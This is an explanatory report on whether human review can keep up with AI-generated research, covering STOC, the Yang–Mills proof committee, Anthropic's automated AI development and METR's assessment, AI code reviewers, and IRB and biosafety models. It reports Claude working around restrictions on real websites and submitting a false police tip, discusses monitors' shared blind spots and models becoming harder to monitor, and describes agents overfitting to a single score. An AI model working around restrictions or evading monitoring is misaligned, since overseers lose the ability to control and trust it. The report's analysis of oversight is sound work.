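The new cap reduces the number of submissions from prolific authors, but nothing limits how many people submit. Other new rules reduce the hours spent on each review. In its call for papers, STOC tells authors to make their case in the first twelve pages, lets reviewers skip the rest, and warns that the committee may reject an opaque paper without a full review. This is a sensible way to save time, but the full proofs are often in the later pages, so some of the time saved would have gone to checking whether the result is true.

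AI tools could do some of that checking. Authors submitting to STOC 2026 could ask for AI feedback beforehand, which the conference aimed to return within 48 hours. The tool checked mathematical rigour, but Woodruff warned in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that it sometimes lacked an area's "folklore", results that specialists know without needing a reference. It could therefore flag a step that an expert would accept. Only the authors received the reports. A year later, the committee's own reviewers are also allowed to use AI, provided it supports rather than replaces their judgement.

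STOC's sister conference, FOCS, has not yet decided on its own changes. Its organisers are asking researchers which of its traditional goals, including selecting top papers, should remain priorities. The survey, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio's *FOCS community survey*, is open until January, and its results are not binding.

### What was left to judge after the computer had checked the proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have long relied on it, but mathematicians had no proof that a theory with the required properties exists in four-dimensional spacetime. OpenAI announced such a proof on 26 October 2026, as part of a larger set of results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company called its manuscripts "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as shepherds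 who would organise groups to understand them. David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) chairs the group for this result. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the group's wider task is to interpret OpenAI's claims about the theory of quarks and the Standard Model of particle physics.

The proof came in two forms. The informal one is 1,147 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026), an article on the French news site Numerama. The formal one is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts every step, the theorem is true as written.

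The committee's work began with checking whether the theorem, as written, captured the intended claim. Suppose somebody wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and the formal theorem is that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that theorem, because an empty list has nothing out of order, and Lean would accept the proof. The theorem also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input, and a person has to notice that this condition is missing.

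Something similar happened with Yang–Mills. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 25 November that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was a bit too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them, so the stated claim needed repair but the mathematics did not. They concluded that for a problem like this the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

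The committee had to compare the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and to see whether the formal proof agreed with the informal one. This takes expert knowledge but much less reading than a line-by-line check. On 3 November, both tasks were under way, and Douglas and colleagues expected to finish very soon. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the Lean proof went up on GitHub, a site for sharing code, on 10 November, with part of the material still to come.

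In the committee's other criticism, Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea. Detecting it requires someone who knows the literature well enough to recognise an argument in a new notation.

People also have to make sense of the result. In September, Scientific American reported on a proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a collaborator had found it with the help of language models. Lean confirmed the proof, so they knew the theorem was true, but Buckmaster said the models' English explanation was barely readable. The pair began working through the steps one by one and rewriting them so that other mathematicians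 could learn from the proof.

### The power to hold a result back

OpenAI gave the Yang–Mills committee the proof before publication, and the committee kept the material private while it checked, a power that a conference committee lacks. Mathematicians objected, and the committee acknowledged good arguments on both sides.

It defended a short delay by citing its own experience. Immediate release would have circulated a theorem that was too weak and a paper with poor credits, without an account of either problem. It also noted that preprint servers already hold papers for a few days while moderators look at them. But only committee members can read a proof while it is secret. Other specialists might also have noticed that the theorem was too weak, perhaps sooner, and could meanwhile have begun to build on the result.

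Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay, but they concluded that the group applying such a policy should not be the one to set it. They want physicists to debate it openly, preferably through a professional society, and until then they will not delay any release. They published all of OpenAI's remaining material the same day, marked as unassessed and with the known problems listed. They gave up a power because nobody had properly granted it, which is unusual for a reviewing body. In practice, they now label material instead of approving it, which takes far less reviewing time before release.

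They had also offered to look at other people's work on the problem and had received several submissions. They will review these as time permits, with help from experts they plan to recruit, but they "cannot promise to review each one".

More results are on the way. OpenAI's 21 September announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes an internal model that had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems since its training began on 28 August, or over four a day. If reviewing each result took five experts two working weeks, the first hundred would need 40,000 hours, about the same as the earlier estimate for the whole STOC programme. Many of these results are probably easier to assess than Yang–Mills, but other companies also have strong models.

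### Why queues grow suddenly

A committee without a deadline builds up a queue. In the simplest model, cases arrive at random and the committee handles them one at a time, with some taking longer than others. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both rates are in cases per week. The formula follows from the average number of cases on the committee's desk, which in this model is arrivals / (capacity − arrivals). Dividing that by the arrival rate gives the time each case spends there. For a committee that can handle ten cases a week:

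| Cases arriving per week | Average cases on the desk | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 weeks |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 weeks |
| 9 | 9 | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 99 | 10 weeks |

If a committee can review ten cases a week, an increase in arrivals from nine to 9.9 a week raises its workload by a tenth but makes the average wait ten times as long. Random arrivals come in bunches, and a committee that is almost always busy has little spare time to clear one bunch before the next arrives. If 12 cases arrive every week, the backlog grows by two a week, or about 100 a year, and the average wait keeps rising.

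Real committees are more complicated because they work on several cases at once, and they can put in extra hours or turn cases away, as the Yang–Mills group reserves the right to do. But the general pattern holds for most queues. A council that must answer quickly needs idle time, which looks like waste to whoever pays for it. Quick answers matter more when the applicant is an AI research system. If the system runs one experiment an hour and doesn't have to stop while it waits, it will complete 1,680 experiments during a ten-week review.

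### Reading a sample

A council that cannot read everything can read a random sample. Suppose it reads a fraction f of the items, and a reader who looks at a flawed item spots the flaw with probability d. The chance of catching any particular flawed item is fd, because the council has to pick it and the reader has to notice the flaw. The chance of missing it is 1 − fd. If there are k flawed items, and the council catches or misses each one independently, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

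1 − (1 − fd)^k

If a council reads 5 per cent of the items and its readers spot 80 per cent of the flaws in them, it has a 4 per cent chance of catching a single flawed item. It has an 87 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs in 50 items at least once. Sampling is therefore good at finding recurring faults but very poor at finding rare ones, however serious.

Reviewing a sample works well for faults that developers have built into an AI research system, such as the selection by test scores in the PNAS audit, because these faults recur until somebody notices them. A single false result would probably not be in the sample, even if other researchers then built on it for a year.

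The 87 per cent figure is optimistic because it assumes that a reader who misses the flaw in one item might still notice it in the next. If instead there is an 80 per cent chance that the readers always spot this kind of flaw and a 20 per cent chance that they never do, the figure falls to 74 per cent, and more repetition cannot raise it above 80. The result also depends on what the readers see. If they missed two-thirds of flaws, as the PNAS auditor did without the logs, a 5 per cent sample would catch the fault repeated 50 times only 57 per cent of the time, even with the formula that gave 87 per cent.

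Reading a somewhat larger sample does little to improve the chance of catching a rare flaw. A council that doubled its staff and read 10 per cent of the items would catch such a flaw 8 per cent of the time. It is better to sort the work into risk tiers and give every item in a tier the same level of review. Suppose the council can read 50 items out of 1,000 and can identify 20 in which an error would do serious harm. It reads all 20 and a sample of 30 from the rest. Its chance of catching a lone flaw among the 20 rises from 4 to 80 per cent, while its chance of catching a fault repeated 50 times among the rest falls from 87 to 71 per cent. That seems a good trade if the council can tell in advance which 20 items matter, but it often can't when the system chooses its own experiments.

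Another option is an AI reviewer, which can read everything. Even if it caught only 60 per cent of flaws, it would be much more likely to find a lone flaw than the human sample, which has a 4 per cent chance. If it also flagged one sound paper in ten, STOC's reviewers would have up to 166 false alarms to check, which is tedious but possible. However, an AI reviewer that cannot recognise some kind of flaw will miss all 50 instances of it. A human sample is worth keeping even where an AI reviewer reads every item, because it has a good chance of finding a flaw repeated that often.

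### Where machines can do the checking

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, is pessimistic about how far machines could take over the work of reviewing results in most of science. It divides research into having ideas, searching for the best candidate solution, and validation, or testing whether an idea is true. AI agents have made the first two much cheaper, but validation still mostly depends on laboratories and institutions, which are slow and expensive. The company expects the resulting validation bottleneck to get worse before it gets better in most disciplines.

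One of its examples concerns liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat it, and Google's Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert. But the example does show that the bottleneck is experimental testing, since Peltz drew on decades of experience and a literature review, and he still could not have known without the cell tests that neither drug worked.

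In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue that groups of AI agents could expand science's capacity to verify results as well as generate them. One agent would propose a model, another would look for inconsistencies and a third would test the model's predictions against data. But they don't think verification capacity is growing fast enough yet. They say AI-written manuscripts are already arriving faster than people can review them, and that false results that slip through can end up in the training data of the next generation of models.

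The reply is strongest in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A program can check every line of a Lean proof of any length, and its verdict does not depend on how familiar the argument is. In the sampling formula, f and d are both practically 100 per cent for errors of logic, so formal checking rules out the rare grave error in a proof that a sample would miss. People still have to do the work that the Yang–Mills committee did, which grows more with the number of theorems than with the length of their proofs.

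Where mathematics isn't in a form that Lean can check, automated review depends on AI reviewers that read ordinary prose. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a system that writes proofs with one that criticises them and sends them back for revision. In February 2026 it solved six of the ten unpublished problems in a challenge called First Proof, the best result of any entrant. Such a reviewer's verdict is useful, but it is only an informed opinion and doesn't prove a result correct as Lean's check does. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects verification to combine AI reviewers with formal checking, and warns of "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. STOC's committee would face much the same problem even if a computer certified all 1,665 of its papers, because the committee would still have to decide which ones deserve a talk.

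The reply also works for problems outside pure mathematics if a program can score the answer. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, writes many candidate algorithms, keeps the highest-scoring ones and varies them, all without anyone watching. A computer can measure how fast an algorithm runs, but a catalyst's score comes from a model of the chemistry, and Google DeepMind treats the highest-scoring catalysts as leads that somebody still has to make and measure.

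The reply holds only partly for data analysis. It covers the calculation, which an AI reviewer with the execution record can rerun, but not assumptions that nobody has written down, such as what an empty cell means in the dementia study.

Using AI reviewers to keep up with AI-generated results mostly fails in laboratory biology, chemistry and medicine. It is worth having them discard bad proposals before anyone tests them, but the remaining proposals still need experiments. If a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and an AI system supplies 2,000, a reviewer that correctly discards nine in ten leaves 200, which is ten years of work. Governments and companies are investing in automated laboratories, which can run more tests, but these are expensive and suit only some fields. They also do more to increase the number of experiments than to shorten each one. A hundred robots can grow a hundred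 cell cultures at the same time, but each culture still takes as long as the cells need to grow.

Google DeepMind has an interest in this argument, since it makes the agents and wants public money for the laboratories that would test their ideas. Its account of the bottleneck still seems right. Its advice on peer review is cautious. It would let reviewers use agents, starting with objective tasks such as finding errors, and wants the agents to show their reasoning and cite evidence.

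Jimenez and colleagues point to a risk in going further. If many groups use the same few models to write proposals and others use those models to judge them, the models may favour proposals that resemble earlier work. An AI reviewer with this bias would shorten the queue but make science narrower, and a committee would not notice by counting false alarms and missed errors, as it normally does. The committee could check for the bias by having people read a random sample of the papers the AI reviewer rejected, but few committees would think to do this when short of time. Companies that use AI to write and review their own code face a similar choice about what their people should review.

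## Anthropic's automated research: when human review becomes the bottleneck

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help with the research and engineering that produce the next Claude models, a practice called automated AI development. Review matters even more here than in other research because an undetected flaw can carry over into the model that does the next round of work. Anthropic has published figures on how much of the work its staff still do themselves, and in 2026 it let an outside group examine some of the data behind those figures.

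### From writing code to directing it

Until 2023, people at Anthropic wrote their own code, and for some time afterwards they used chatbots for short snippets. In February 2025 the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit files and run programs itself. Before then, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

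The first figure is probably too low, because Anthropic's method fails to credit Claude with some of its lines and includes automatically generated files in the remainder. The second almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it counts lines without measuring their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

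METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is more sceptical of such surveys. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

In September, Anthropic introduced a measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that tracks human supervision more closely than code or output does. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI development work, with people providing only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In a 2025 survey by Anthropic, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20 per cent of their work. The survey asked a different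 question, so the results don't form a single trend, but the rise from 1 to 26 per cent alone is very fast for any organisation that has to adapt its supervision to it.

Someone who supervises at a high level without reading the intermediate steps lacks what Passi and Singh call observation. Anthropic therefore also measures how well it can oversee its agents and intervene in their work. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can monitor these measures and report incidents.

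### METR's outside check

METR carried out an assessment of this kind between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time people worked on it, holding some fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

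METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on an index of many benchmark scores, which showed progress 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

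The pace of progress has therefore roughly doubled, while engineers merge eight times as much code and researchers feel four times as productive. These figures are compatible because building a better model also takes computing power for experiments and people to choose which experiments to run. Estimates differ on how much faster staff must work to double the pace. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making staff about five times as fast would be enough. METR's result fits Redwood's guess better, unless Anthropic's staff had become about forty times as productive by the autumn.

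METR's findings also suggest that the 26 per cent of the work Claude leads may not include the most important parts. As Globaia summarises them, the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers see "signs of life".

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. This is a reasonable compromise for a company with secrets, but readers have to trust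 METR's judgement.

An episode from August shows how much difference the private evidence can make. In its public risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Readers with only the public version could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more.

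The difference matters for Anthropic's own safety rules, which include thresholds for how far AI has accelerated the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who judged from the later assessment that Anthropic had passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". When reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, whoever chooses the analysis largely decides whether the company has crossed a threshold of two. It seems unwise to leave that choice to Anthropic alone, yet METR can only publish its disagreement and cannot make the company act on it.

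### Agents that designed their own experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published what it calls its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. Claude investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People will face the same problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

In an experiment of this kind, a strong model learns from the answers of a weak one, some of which are wrong. The floor is the score the weak model gets on its own. The ceiling is the score the strong model gets when it learns from correct answers instead. The measure of success is how much of the distance between them a method covers:

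performance gap recovered = (score reached − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, and the Claude agents recovered 97 per cent. If the floor were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80, those results would put the strong model at about 64.6 per cent and 79.4 per cent. The agents designed every experiment themselves. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

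The agents worked for 800 hours in total, using about $18,000 of computing power, while two people working ordinary hours would work about 80 hours in a week. A fairer comparison would give the people ten weeks, though few laboratories would wait that long if they could get the result for $18,000.

People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic describes setting this direction as the only meaningful role people played, but it was important because it gave the agents a clear score, which most research questions lack. With that score, the agents could try many ideas and keep what worked without asking anyone whether they were making progress.

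The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the large ones that a company sells. One likely reason is that a search guided by a single score finds methods that suit the models and data used to compute that score. The PNAS audit found a related problem in older research systems, which chose experiments by their test scores. A reviewer could have read all the agents' logs, found every step sound and still not known that the method would work less well elsewhere. Testing the method on a different model was a better check, and people could specify that test without reading everything the agents had done.

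A council supervising projects like this one would therefore do well to spend its time on the rubric before the work starts and on an independent test after it ends. Both take far less time than following 800 hours of work. But the council would know little about what the agents did during the work and would need another way to notice if they broke a rule.

### The wait for a person

Anthropic reported in June that human code review had become a new bottleneck. It explained this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If review takes a share r of the time and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

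overall speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

If review takes a fifth of the time in a research process and everything else becomes ten times as fast, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times as fast, and review takes up 71 per cent of the remaining time. Even if everything else took no time at all, the process would be only five times as fast. Anyone who wants to speed it up further will then look for time to save in review.

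*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, found that by August agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person.

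Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Some of the agents' idle time is spent waiting for human approval. For example, an agent may pause before changing a shared system because someone wanted it to ask first. If a company treats all such time as waste, the easiest way to reduce it is to let agents proceed without asking.

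Employees have mostly responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, which is building tools that make the agents' work visible and monitoring what the agents do. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent of interactive sessions. This is a better response than checking the agents less often, because it helps people observe what the agents do.

Some evidence suggests that quality has held up. The study compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who had not. Those using agents produced much more code, and Anthropic later deleted or reversed the agents' code about as often as code written by people. However, the engineers did not adopt agents at random, and people reverse a change only if they notice a problem. The result is reassuring about bugs that crash a program but much less so about faults that quietly distort an experiment, especially if people are reading less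 of the code than before.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is odd because Anthropic says that review is already a bottleneck. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can only guess why the two differ. People may be finding ways to review faster, or more of the work may be going ahead with less review. Given the rise from 1 to 26 per cent, the second is likely to be at least part of the explanation.

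Reviewers could also become scarce. Junior staff make up 9 per cent of Anthropic's new technical hires, down from 27 per cent, and engineers have usually learned to recognise bad code by doing junior work.

### What an AI reviewer catches

Anthropic's main remedy is to use AI for code review. Claude now checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website.

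All these bugs had got past the company's existing checks and caused trouble, so catching a third of them would have been an improvement, though the reviewer would have missed the rest. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of false alarms. The reviewer would be useful if it flagged one change in fifty, but engineers would soon ignore it if it flagged every second one.

The test may also overstate the reviewer's ability. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers that Claude is now catching, but most new code comes from Claude, and people and models tend to make different kinds of mistakes. If a model has not learned that a function fails on leap days, it will misuse the function when writing code and miss the error when reviewing it. The bugs that remain in Claude's code are therefore disproportionately ones that Claude has trouble detecting. A fresh copy of the same model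 may still catch careless slips because it doesn't start with the author's assumptions, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge.

Suppose a change contains 100 bugs and each of two reviewers catches 60 per cent of bugs on average. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer catches 24 of the 40 bugs that the first one missed, and 16 get through. If the second has nearly the same blind spots, it may catch only five of the 40, and 35 get through. Each reviewer scores 60 per cent in both cases when tested separately. A company can tell the cases apart only by testing the reviewers together, on bugs that it planted or found by other means.

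A model from another company would probably share fewer blind spots, but it would still share some because developers train on much of the same public text and code. Automatic tests and experienced engineers provide more independent checks. A test's result doesn't depend on what the author believed, and an engineer who has spent years running a system knows things about it that nobody wrote down. As with papers, people should also read a random sample of the changes that the AI reviewer approved.

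AI systems also monitor agents while they work. Developers typically have one advanced model read another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. If models come to plan less of their work in readable text, even a highly capable monitor will have less evidence to examine.

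### Judging which research is worth doing

Code reviewers mostly look for errors, but research reviewers also have to decide which ideas deserve time and computing power. Anthropic tested a similar skill using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It judged the model's suggestion better in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

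The comparison favours the models because Anthropic chose moments where the person had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, where the person had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. An AI adviser with this record would be most helpful to researchers who have gone wrong, who usually don't know it yet, and would mostly distract the others.

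In *TASTE*, published in August, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge whole research ideas. They asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, then compared the answers with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for people. Even qualified people would apparently disagree with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs, so a council of experts should not expect to agree easily.

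With 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about ten percentage points in either direction. The best model's 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing, but the gap between it and the human estimate is too large to be due to chance alone. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. There is no sign of the rapid improvement that the same generation of models has shown in mathematics and programming, though the differences in scores could be due to chance and don't prove that newer models have worse judgement.

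A majority vote among several weak judges can be more accurate than a single judge. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 13 judges is right 77 per cent of the time, the same as the human estimate. But the errors of 13 copies of one model are far from independent. The copies will mostly give the same answer, so the majority will be right little more than 60 per cent of the time, and their near-unanimity will make the answer look more certain than it is. A panel of different models would do better, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

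For now, people should still decide which research to pursue, as they did in the April project. AI reviewers can do more where there is something definite to find, such as a bug or a number that does not match the logs. This division also makes sense given people's limited time, because a research team has far more lines of code to read than decisions to make about direction.

### Two months before anyone reported it

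On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Some incidents occurred while Anthropic was testing the models and others during everyday use within the company. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

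In July, a model sent a false tip to a police website. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did no harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

AI agents usually log what they do, so the problem was probably that nobody looked at the right part of the log in time, rather than that information was missing. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and fairly old. A company that assigns reviews to risk tiers by model capability would put Haiku near the bottom. Assigning tiers by what the model does would instead put any message to an outside organisation near the top, whichever model sent it. This would be more likely to catch an incident like this one, and software can do it automatically by flagging every form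 that an agent submits to an outside website.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this is control rather than oversight. A model with no connection cannot contact a police force, even if nobody reads its logs for two months, so the measure works well when human attention is scarce. However, tests without the live internet are less realistic and may not reveal how a model behaves when it has access. The suspension also doesn't cover ordinary internal use, where some of the incidents happened and where agents often need the internet to do their jobs.

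### A 14-day wait

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research to make models more capable. Without a pause, a new model can help build its successor as soon as it exists. Anthropic had warned in June that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

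Two weeks is enough time for a lot of testing. Automated tests can run around the clock, specialists can try to make the model misbehave, and an AI monitor can read every test session and flag suspicious ones for people to review. The company could also replay old research sessions whose outcomes it knows, as it did with the 129 wrong turns, to see whether the new model steers them in a harmful direction.

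Ruling out rare problems takes more people. If reviewers examine 3,000 sessions and find no misbehaviour, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than one session in a thousand, provided they would have recognised it and the sessions resemble real use. At 15 minutes a session, that takes 750 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for nine or ten people. A company of Anthropic's size can afford this, but a model that then runs a million sessions could still misbehave in hundreds of them.

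Some kinds of review take longer than two weeks. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment, and the false police tip took about two months to come to light. A wait also can't reveal much about problems that appear only when the model does real capabilities research, because the wait postpones that work. An effect on the next model, such as a subtle fault in its training data, might not be visible until months later. Anthropic would need to keep checking the model's research after the wait ends, and to keep records good enough to find and undo the model's contributions.

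What happens when the fourteen-day wait ends matters as much as its length. If work starts automatically, reviewers who have found something worrying but don't yet understand it are under pressure to finish or give up. Their position would be stronger if someone outside the research teams, perhaps the board or the trust that helps choose it, could extend the wait until the reviewers had an answer. This would be close to the prior approval that researchers already need before they experiment on people.

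## Ethics boards and biosafety committees: permission before research begins

In the United States, researchers who want to study people usually need permission from an institutional review board, or IRB. Researchers who work with engineered genes or organisms usually need permission from an institutional biosafety committee. Both have judged research from written plans for about fifty years, which makes them an obvious model for a council that would approve AI research in advance.

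### Why research on people needs permission

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Its doctors misled the men about their illness and kept penicillin from them after it had become the standard cure. The study ended after the press exposed it, and in 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which made IRB review a condition of federal health research grants. The doctors had openly published papers on the study for decades, but the agency running it also decided whether to continue it.

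An institutional review board (IRB), not the researcher, decides whether a study of human subjects may begin. The federal rules, *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2017), require a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study at a meeting only if a majority of its members are present, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present vote in favour. If three members of a five-member board attend, two votes are therefore enough to approve a study.

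The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. It can send someone to watch the research, and it can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Officials at the institution can block a study that the board has approved, but they can't allow one that it hasn't. The board has much more power over a study than METR has over Anthropic.

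Not every study goes to a meeting. The rules sort research into three tracks:

- Exempt: certain low-risk studies, such as anonymous surveys and most taste tests, need no approval from the board, although some need a limited check on privacy.
- Expedited: the chair or an experienced member can review a study alone if it is of a listed type and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life or a routine medical examination. The same track covers minor changes to approved studies. A lone reviewer can approve a study but cannot reject it.
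- Full: the board discusses everything else at a meeting and reviews it again at least once a year.

### One study from application to analysis

Suppose Priya, a diabetes researcher, wants to know how a 36-hour fast affects 40 people with type 2 diabetes. Her study needs full review because a long fast can push blood sugar dangerously low in people who take certain diabetes drugs. An anonymous survey about fasting would be exempt, and the chair could probably approve a study that took a few small blood samples from healthy adults.

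Priya submits the protocol, which sets out every step of the study, along with the consent form and the recruitment advert. At the meeting, a physician wants her to exclude people who use insulin. The non-scientist cannot follow the paragraph about low blood sugar and doubts that participants will. The board asks her to exclude insulin users, make the paragraph clearer, and provide a glucose monitor for each participant. She makes the changes, and the board approves the study.

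Three months later, Priya wants to extend the fast to 48 hours and has to ask the board first. Then a participant faints after 30 hours. Priya ends that fast immediately, because researchers may depart from the protocol to remove an immediate hazard, and reports the incident to the board. The board can suspend the study while it investigates.

An IRB normally stops its annual review once the last participant has finished and only the data analysis remains. This makes sense for protecting participants, because the physical risks are over by then. But an AI agent such as Robin's Finch would do most of its work at this stage. An institution that relied on its IRB to supervise AI research would therefore get little oversight of that work, and the board was never meant to check whether the published result is right.

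### Biosafety committees and the people next door

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to move genes from one organism into another, and some of them worried about what might escape from the laboratory. In 1974 a group of leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions, and a year later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its first guidelines for this work. The current version dates from April 2024.

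The guidelines require each institution to have a biosafety committee with at least five members. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* (2026) notes that a draft policy NIH issued this year would keep the minimum of two outside members. It makes sense for a biosafety committee to have more outsiders than an IRB, because an escaped microbe can infect people who never consented, whereas a participant in Priya's study signs a consent form. A 2019 proposal would build committees for AI research on the same pattern.

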